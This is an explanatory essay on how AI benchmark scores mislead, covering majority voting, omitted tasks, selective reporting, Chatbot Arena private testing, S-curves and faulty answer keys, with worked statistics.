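xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives it 93.3% on AIME 2025, the 30-question mathematics competition, at "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The abbreviation stands for consensus at 64. The model answers each question 64 times, and the evaluator grades only its most common answer. With one attempt per question, Grok 3 scored 77.3%, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*.

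Voting helps because right answers are the same, while wrong ones often differ. Suppose a model gets a question right on 40% of attempts and gives no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time. In 64 attempts, it will give the right answer about 26 times and the most common wrong answer about six times. The vote is almost certain to be right, although a user who asks once has a 60% chance of getting a wrong answer. If the model's most common answer is wrong, voting lowers the score, because it usually discards the right answers the model occasionally gives.

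Averaging repeated attempts, as Willison and Balunovic and colleagues did on the same competition, makes the score steadier without raising it on average. Giving credit if *any* attempt succeeds raises it a great deal. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, of doing so at least once in eight independent attempts.

xAI's chart put both versions of Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which had 86.6%. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out o3-mini-high's own score with 64 votes, as ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3 of having misleading* (2025) reports. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin denied any wrongdoing and pointed to OpenAI's own past conduct. The objection was a good one whatever OpenAI had done before. With one attempt, Grok 3 was 9.3 points behind its rival, and with voting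 it was 6.7 points ahead. xAI did name the method in its announcement, but a reader needed to know what "cons@64" meant to see that it decided the order.

### GPT-5 and the missing 23 tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, each with tests that check the model's fix. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on it. This score leaves out 23 tasks that OpenAI said did not run reliably on its systems.

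GPT-5's announced score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 successes. Its score on the full set would be between 71.4% (357/500), if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.0% (380/500), if it solved them all. The true figure is probably close to the announced one, because OpenAI says it omitted the tasks for technical reasons, not because they were difficult. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that its own 16 exclusions changed GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points, from 59.9% to 59.8%.

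OpenAI's comparison with its older model o3, which scored 69.1%, used the same 477 tasks, so the omissions don't favour either model. The prompts differed because OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short instruction to verify its solutions thoroughly, but OpenAI reports that the same instruction did not help o3. Comparisons with other developers' models are less reliable, because the set of tasks can differ. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. A difference of a point or two between companies could come from the choice of tasks.

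This is the mildest and best documented of the three cases. OpenAI names all 23 tasks, so a rival could leave out the same ones. Judging by Epoch AI's list of possible explanations, OpenAI published neither the internal scaffold nor the exact compute behind o3's December 2024 result.

### When a trend line mixes settings

Scores on a trend line stop being comparable if the test settings change partway through. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in a paper of that name and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. A line through these two scores rises 66 percentage points in 22 months.

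The early score most likely did not involve tools. Under the test's standard procedure, a model gives an answer and an estimate of its confidence, which suggests plain questions and answers. OpenAI's later results without tools, 5.4% for GPT-4.1 and 20.2% for o3, are also consistent with this. It remains an inference, since the test's makers are not known to have stated it as a rule. If it is right, the rise from 8% to 74.2% reflects both better models and the addition of tools, and separating the two would require a score for Fable 5.2 without tools.

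Grok 4 shows roughly how large the problem is. In July 2025, a forecaster could have continued the series from 8% with either Grok 4's 25.4% without tools, a rise of 2.9 points a month, or Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4%, a rise of 6.1 points a month. Extended in a straight line, the first series reaches 100% in September 2027 and the second in April 2026. The forecasts are 17 months apart, although the models and their dates are practically the same. Tools don't account for the whole rise, because OpenAI's scores without tools also rose, to 24.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025.

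Including tools is reasonable if the question is what AI systems can do, since people use these systems with tools. The forecaster then needs earlier scores with tools as well, or should treat the addition of tools as a break in the series.

Outside evaluators also change their testing methods, so their older and newer scores are not always comparable. Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified scaffold in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the old results from its default chart, which is the right fix, but an expensive one. In November 2025, it raised FrontierMath's limit on how much text a model could process by a factor of ten, because models were increasingly reaching the limit, but it re-ran only a selection of recent, strong models. Epoch AI's capability index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning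 effort and hosting company. This avoids penalising a model for a faulty host, but it also gives an advantage to models tested under more settings, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

### How much of a difference is chance?

Even under fixed settings, another set of similar questions would give a somewhat different score. The *standard error* estimates how large that variation typically is.

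Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If a model gets a share p of all such questions right, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. For a model that gets 85% of them right, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. The true rate lies within two standard errors of the score about 95% of the time, so a score of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 90%. Halving the error would take four times as many questions, or 792.

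If two models each took a separate test of 198 questions, their scores would have to differ by about 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A smaller difference is enough when both take the same test, because neither gets an easier set and the evaluator can compare them question by question. Asking each question several times reduces only part of the error. On AIME 2025, a score of 90% can still have a standard error of about 5.5 points because the test has only 30 questions.

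Rankings often ignore standard error. Vals AI's final *SWE-bench Verified* ranking, from September 2026, lists the top three models at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, all on the same scaffold. The standard error at that level is about 0.8 points, as large as the gap between first and third.

### Do developers inflate their scores?

Epoch AI tested whether developers' scores are generally too high, as the three launches might suggest. For one leading model from each of eight developers, it compared the announced GPQA Diamond score with its own measurement.

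| Model | Announced | Epoch AI | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

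No difference is larger than one standard error, and Epoch AI found no sign that developers had used majority voting without disclosing it. The announced figure for Mistral Large comes from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed.

This is good evidence against large inflation on this test, but weaker evidence against small inflation. Both scores in each row come from the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions affects both equally. The noise in the difference is therefore smaller than the standard error in the table, and Epoch AI's statistical test could easily miss an excess of a point or two. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores reported higher ones than Epoch AI measured, and the average excess across all seven was 1.1 points. That could still be chance. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, at least six of seven would be higher about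 6% of the time.

Agreement is also easiest on tests like GPQA Diamond, where the questions are multiple choice and the model needs no scaffold. Epoch AI warns that the result may not hold for other benchmarks, and the FrontierMath and SWE-bench results give good reason to take the warning seriously. Developers can honestly report scores that nobody else obtains, because their set-up is different.

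### Standard reporting formats

The obvious remedy is to publish the settings along with the score. Batzner and colleagues offer a common file format for this, *Every Eval Ever*, with fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how they calculated the score. An optional second file holds the model's answer to each question. Fields can be left blank so that contributors can add old results. The database keeps conflicting scores side by side, and by May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results.

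*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public site built from such records. The site shows which settings are missing, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether different reports agree. The similarly named *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a model's results on a single page. When Dhar and colleagues filled in a page for the small model Qwen3-4B-Base, they had to leave the scoring measure blank for six of the 11 benchmarks.

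Larger databases have equally wide gaps. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the limit on output length from 95.6%. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, no record included the evaluation plan or limits. On 180 model–benchmark pairs reported by both the developer and an outsider, outsiders provided an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers provided 0.0%.

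The zero probably understates what developers disclose, because it reflects only the database's records, which may omit settings that a developer explained in a footnote. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement, for example, gives the reasoning effort and the omitted tasks, but not the temperature.

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of these differences may be due to chance, especially on small tests.

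Fuller records let Batzner and colleagues compare results question by question when they re-ran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public test suite. On one test, the official record for the model Pythia contained empty answers, each scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and a low score above zero. On another, the same instructions had selected different questions because a software change had reordered the data. An average score would have hidden both causes. Some smaller disagreements remained unexplained, and converting a score from one set-up to another still requires running the model again. The researchers conservatively estimate that repeating just the runs already in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

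## How much can choosing which results to publish improve a model's apparent rank?

A developer can make a model look better than it is by publishing only the model's best results, even if every published number is correct. Simple statistics give a good idea of how much this helps.

### The best of several tries

Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants of a model once each and publishes the highest score. The scores differ only because of noise, so the highest one belongs to the luckiest variant. With two variants, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the published score is too high by half the gap, on average. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gap is 2σ/√π, and the published score is too high by about 0.56σ on average.

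For n variants, the expected gain in standard deviations of noise is

E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. This is a special case of the formula given by Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*. It weights each possible score x by the chance that one variant gets x and all the others score lower. A University of Washington table gives 1.54 for ten variants. For 27 variants, the answer is 2.0, using an approximation from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. Most of the gain comes from the first few tries, since going from ten variants to 27 adds less than half a standard deviation. The same numbers apply to a developer that runs one model ten times and reports the best run.

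### The best six of 15 benchmarks

Suppose two developers have models with the same average score across 15 benchmarks. The difference between the models' scores varies from benchmark to benchmark, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. Each developer publishes scores for only the six benchmarks on which its own model does best relative to the other.

The six largest of 15 normal draws average 0.92 standard deviations above the mean, so the first developer's table shows its model ahead by 3.7 points on average. The second developer picks from the other end of the same list, so its table has no benchmarks in common with the first and shows its own model ahead by 3.7 points on average. If each benchmark is equally likely to favour either model, there is a 70% chance that both developers can fill their tables entirely with wins.

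Real benchmarks overlap, since a model that is good at one programming test is usually good at others. This reduces the effect, but if the 15 benchmarks came in five groups of three with identical margins within each group, the published lead would still be 0.83 standard deviations.

The November 2026 launches look a lot like this example because their highlighted results had almost no tests in common, though such a pattern can also have innocent causes.

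### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection is hard to study because outsiders usually can't see the unpublished results. Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and now Arena), where users vote between two models' answers, is a partial exception. A model rated 50 points above another on Arena wins about 57% of their direct comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million of these "battles" with the leaderboard's history, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The public records left out unreleased models, so the researchers ran a script that took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. The answers attributed 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and ten to Google. The researchers found 16 more from Meta on the separate image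 leaderboard, and none from academic labs.

These counts are approximate because a model's answer about its origin can be wrong. For example, some of the leaderboard's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies in question.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private models' ratings, so they submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B got 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena objected that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. They do, but a developer that can choose between two noisy ratings will still publish the higher one.

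The two sides disagreed much more about the gain from testing many variants. An early version of the researchers' simulation put it at 100 points or more. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena pointed out that this result depended entirely on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. The paper's main text now gives a smaller gain, although one of its summary boxes still gives 100 points for ten variants. LMArena's own estimate comes from *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

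| Estimate | Variants tested | Are they equally good? | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, simulation | 50 | Yes | About 11 points |
| Singh and colleagues, formula | 50 | Yes | About 18 points |
| Singh and colleagues, simulation | 20 | No | About 50 points |
| Singh and colleagues, formula | 50 | No | About 56 points |

The two sides nearly agree when the variants are equally good. After 3,000 votes, the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The researchers' formula multiplies this by √(2 ln n), which is an upper limit on E(n). Using the more exact value E(50) = 2.25, the gain from 50 variants is 14 points, and the gain from Meta's 27 would be about 13.

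The larger figures depend on some variants being truly better than others. In one of the researchers' examples, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Noise raises the standard deviation of the measured ratings to √(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21, so the best of 27 variants would measure about 42 points above average. About 38 of those points would reflect a real difference and 4 would be luck.

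LMArena is therefore right that most of the larger gain is not a measurement error, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. It also notes that the bias from luck shrinks as new votes come in. Adding 9,000 votes to the first 3,000 would reduce a 13-point bias to about 3 points. But the developer announces the rating on launch day, before most of those votes are cast. "Better" here means only that voters prefer the variant's answers.

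Private testing also gives developers more data. When the researchers went from one variant on the leaderboard to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. LMArena objected that the paper put the share for open models at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

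To measure the effect of training on leaderboard data, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures. With no leaderboard data, it won 23.5% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard. With 30% leaderboard data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show a similar gain on the live leaderboard. That objection is reasonable, but the experiment still shows that a model can get much better at this type of prompt without getting better at everything.

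### Llama 4 Maverick

The argument that private testing merely finds the best model works only if the developer then releases the model it tested. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score from a different version than the one people could download. The announcement, quoted by Willison, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", which ranked second.

On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In an accompanying statement, reproduced by Willison, it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The model's answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, behind older models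 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on benchmark questions, calling it "simply not true".

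In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes his remarks. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was critical of Meta in general, but his account fits what LMArena had already published.

Choosing the luckiest of several equally good variants is very unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places. Meta published the rating of a model tuned for voters under the name of a different model that had not been tuned this way.

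### What the leaderboard changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the score of every variant tested, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time. LMArena adopted neither proposal, answering that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the cherry-picking. A developer could still test dozens of models and release the one that scored highest, without disclosing the other scores.

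LMArena became more open about its rules. It stated explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear. According to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena began a public list of retired models in June 2025 and promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from that July. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) no longer includes the promise to share all votes and offers "a fraction" of the data. In September 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* introduced a "preliminary" label for models tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough fresh votes have come in, which corrects for lucky early scores but not for the advantage of choosing among variants.

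Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a rating listed before the full public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena delists the model until it can be retested. Arena still shares the results of private tests only with the developer.

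### Four kinds of selection

Developers can choose among variants, benchmarks, rivals and dates, and the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

The evidence is strongest for variant selection. Meta advertised the rating of a Maverick version it did not release, and the scraped battles show that it tested many variants. We can only infer that Meta chose the experimental version because it had the highest rating of the 27, since nobody outside the company has published the other ratings.

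The wide variety of benchmarks in announcements shows that developers also choose which ones to publish, but it is much harder to show that they leave out a test because of a bad result. Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. He suspected that GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, but had no scores to prove it.

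The choice of rival is the easiest to check because the announcement names the rival. Chan found that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the better GPT-4 Turbo. The older scores gave Opus a lead of 84.9% to 67% on the programming test HumanEval. Opus lost to GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find both scores. He didn't think Anthropic had acted unreasonably, since it used OpenAI's own published figures and mentioned in a footnote that others had reported higher ones. He also thought Opus was slightly better in practice. There is no proof that Anthropic chose the older scores to get a larger lead.

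*Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that, on several benchmarks, an early version of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro but lost to o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A chart of those results would rank Behemoth first if it included only the first three rivals and last if it included only the other three.

The evidence for date selection is mostly indirect. Google took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it a day later with another model. Singh and colleagues infer that Google was testing several variants at once, because developing a new model takes longer than a week. The date can also affect the score. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran a benchmark of everyday tasks every day for 15 days in August 2026, and the top three models often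 swapped places. If the days were independent, a developer that published only its best daily score could expect to gain about 1.7 standard deviations of the daily noise. There is no evidence that any developer has done this.

### What selection does to a trend line

A published score is the true score plus whatever selection adds. If selection adds the same amount every year, the trend line is too high but has the right slope. For example, if the true frontier rises by 10 points a year and selection always adds 3, the line still rises by 10 points a year but reaches any given threshold about three and a half months early.

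Selection changes the apparent rate of progress only if its effect grows or shrinks. If true progress is 10 points a year and the effect of selection grows from 0 to 3 points over two years, progress appears to be 11.5 points a year. If the effect then falls back to 0 over the next two years, perhaps because of stricter rules, progress appears to slow to 8.5 points a year. A forecaster can cause the same false slowdown by starting a series with developers' own scores and continuing it with an outside evaluator's.

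Testing more variants can't keep steepening a trend line by much. Going from one variant to 27 raises the expected best score by 2.0 standard deviations of noise, but doubling from 27 to 54 adds only about 0.3. Tuning a model for a particular test has no such built-in limit, so it could distort the slope more. Forecasters also introduce some selection when they fit a frontier line, which uses only record scores. The line's upward bias grows slowly as more models are tested, even if every developer publishes every result.

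These effects matter more for rankings than for long trends. The record on AIME 2025 rose by more than 80 points in 15 months, so a bias of a few points would hardly change that trend, but it can easily change which of two new models ranks first.

The four kinds of selection also affect a trend line differently. Choosing the best variant raises individual points. Leaving out a benchmark removes points from that benchmark's series, probably the low ones. Choosing a weak rival for comparison doesn't change the new model's own score. Delaying a release moves the model's point to a later date, which makes progress look slower until the model comes out.

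## Why does the curve on a fixed test flatten?

Scores on a fixed benchmark often follow an S-curve, partly because of the test itself. The curve can appear even when models improve at a steady rate.

### How steady progress becomes an S-curve

Suppose that every task has a difficulty and every model an ability, both on the same scale, and that a model solves exactly those tasks whose difficulty is below its ability. Its score is then the share of tasks below its ability. Suppose also that the test has a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between, so that a histogram of the difficulties looks like a bell. When a weak model improves a little, it gains only the few tasks in the left tail. A middling model that improves by the same amount gains many tasks from the centre. A strong model has only the few tasks in the right tail left to gain.

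If the bell is a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal curve with heavier tails, the score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)),

where θ is the model's ability relative to the middle of the test. The table shows what happens when θ rises by exactly one unit a year.

| Year | Ability θ | Score | Gain in points | Straight line through years 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | | 4% |
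| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 27% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 96% |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 119% |

The ability rose by one unit every year, but the annual gain in score fell from 23 points between years 1 and 3 to 7 points by year 5. A forecaster who has only the scores from years 1 to 3 would predict 96% for year 4 and an impossible 119% for year 5. Someone reading the chart in year 5 could easily conclude that progress has slowed by more than two-thirds.

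Real models don't have such a clean cut-off, since they fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones. If the chance of success falls gradually as difficulty rises, the curve becomes wider and less steep but keeps its S shape.

A different mix of difficulties changes the shape. If a test has the same number of tasks at every difficulty level, the score rises in a straight line until it reaches the ceiling. If it has one cluster of easy tasks and another of hard ones, the score stalls halfway and appears to have plateaued until models reach the hard cluster. This may be why an S-curve doesn't always fit best in practice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Krakauer found that a straight line fit the record scores about as well as a logistic curve (AIC of 43.5 against 44.3).

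### Counting errors instead of points

A five-point gain removes a tenth of a model's errors when the score rises from 50% to 55%, but half of them when it rises from 90% to 95%.

The *odds* capture this difference. They are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, s / (1 − s), and they go from 1 to 1.2 in the first case and from 9 to 19 in the second. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds undoes the S-curve exactly:

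ln(s / (1 − s)) = θ.

On this *log-odds* scale, the scores of 27%, 50% and 73% become −1, 0 and 1, and a straight line through them correctly predicts 88% and 95%. The step from 50% to 55% is 0.20 units, or about ten weeks of progress in the example, while the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75 units, or nine months.

The AIME 2025 results of Balunovic and colleagues show how much the choice of scale can matter. Out of 120 attempts, o1 got 22 wrong, o4-mini got 10 wrong four months later, and GPT-5 got 6 wrong four months after that. The gain fell from 10 percentage points to 3.3, which looks like a sharp slowdown. The slowdown is much milder when measured by the reduction in errors, which was 55% and then 40%. One or two more right answers from GPT-5 would have removed most or all of that milder slowdown.

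Log-odds become very noisy near the ceiling because so few errors remain. On a test of 198 questions, going from 195 right answers to 196 raises the score by only half a percentage point, but it raises the log-odds by 0.41, or about five months of progress in the example. The method also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, which is often untrue.

### Progress near zero

The curve is also flat at the bottom, where gains in ability raise the score only slightly. In the three years before the table begins, the model in the example would have scored 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.7%. On a test of 30 questions, it would usually have got nothing right in the first two of those years, although its ability was rising just as fast. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

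Some benchmarks are designed to start with very low scores. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested candidate questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* on leading models and kept those that the models failed. They warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Scores on long tasks can also stay near zero while models improve. If a model must get all n steps of a task right, and gets each one right with independent probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. The model's error rate per step halves from one row of the table to the next.

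| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 98.75% | 88% | 53% |
| 99.4% | 94% | 73% |

On the 50-step task, the first halving of errors doesn't visibly change the score, and the third raises it by 20 points. Scores on a benchmark made up of such tasks would stay flat for a while and then climb steeply. On real tasks, a mistake matters less when the model can notice it and go back, so the formula explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts a particular score.

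The same arithmetic was central to a debate about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which smaller language models scored at or near chance while larger ones did much better, and called these abilities *emergent*. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that the suddenness often came from the scoring rule. An arithmetic answer usually counts only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its accuracy on whole five-digit answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. Larger test sets also revealed small but real scores in models that had seemed to be at zero.

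Scoring rules explain many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, later found tasks on which models stay at chance until their error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even under a smooth scoring rule. The jump is also real for anyone who needs the whole sum to be right, because partial credit is little use to them.

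### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

If the answer key is wrong on a tenth of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90%. In the example, the scores for years 3 to 6 would be 66%, 79%, 86% and 88%, instead of 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Converting the scores to log-odds corrects for this only if the forecaster knows the true ceiling. If the forecaster assumes a ceiling of 100%, the annual gains after year 3 would appear to be 0.69, 0.45 and 0.24 units, although ability still rises by a full unit each year.

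Faults in a test also matter more as models improve. If 5 questions in 100 are impossible, they account for a tenth of the wrong answers from a model that scores 50% and half of those from a model that scores 90%.

Estimates of the share of wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam vary a lot. A review by FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Phan and colleagues responded with their own reviews, which found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

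In *HLE-Verified*, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. A repair didn't necessarily correct a wrong answer, since ten of the team's 19 categories of error concern the written solution that comes with an answer, which isn't graded. The change in scores better indicates how many errors affected grading. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up between a sixth and a third of the test.

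This revision calls for some caution, partly because Alibaba develops the Qwen models, which compete on the same benchmark. The reviewers also used models' answers to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. This could have biased the new answer key towards answers that models tend to produce, although human experts made the final decisions.

Even by the lowest of these estimates, a high score is closer to the maximum than it appears. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. If 15.4% of the questions are unanswerable as graded, the highest possible score is about 85%, and the model has solved 88% of the answerable questions.

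The June 2026 audit of FrontierMath found errors at every level of difficulty and raised scores across the board. By Epoch AI's count, 128 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers and 19 of the 50 in the hardest tier were corrected or removed.

### When models pass impossible tasks

In programming tests, the answer key is a set of automatic checks on the model's code, and these can reject correct code or accept incorrect code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the reviews found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%).

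In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the checks required a specific detail that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its checks import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features that weren't in the description. One task's description covers only one bug, but its checks cover three.

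The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500, which suggests a ceiling of about 84%, only about three points above the record of 80.9% at the time of the audit. Seven months later, Vals AI's final ranking had a model at 97.0%. On the full 500 tasks, that would be 485 successes, including at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks.

Part of the explanation is probably that models had seen the solutions in training, which a later section covers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the model mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that the task description didn't state, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A ceiling estimated from faulty tasks therefore applies only to a model that knows nothing about the task beyond its description.

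OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a human check found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best model had already scored 80.3%, so by that estimate it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was weak checks that let incomplete fixes pass. Weak checks raise the score and overly strict checks lower it, but the total doesn't show how far these effects cancel out.

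Faults can change rankings as well. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a method that flags questions that an unusual number of models fail, which a language model and human reviewers then check. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. One question marked "$5.00" wrong because the answer key had "$5". After the researchers corrected one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. On FrontierMath, by contrast, the order of the models barely changed, so the effect on rankings depends on whether the faults affect some models more than others.

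### How many benchmarks have saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure saturation across 60 text-only benchmarks. If the top models' scores can't be told apart but aren't yet close to the ceiling, the paper calls this *stagnation* rather than saturation, since a new kind of model may pull ahead later.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ − s₅, with the noise expected in that gap:

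R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = e^(−R²).

A value near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. The researchers estimate the noise with the usual standard error formula, but replace the number of questions with its square root. Without this change, the largest benchmarks, with hundreds of thousands of questions, would have almost no noise and would hardly ever count as saturated.

Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 198-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The square root of 198 is about 14, so the noise in the gap is 9.9 points, R is 0.51 and the index is 0.77. The researchers count 0.7 or above as high saturation. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, the noise is 3.7 points and the index is 0.16. The ordinary formula would give noise of only 2.6 points for the smaller test and 0.4 points for the larger one.

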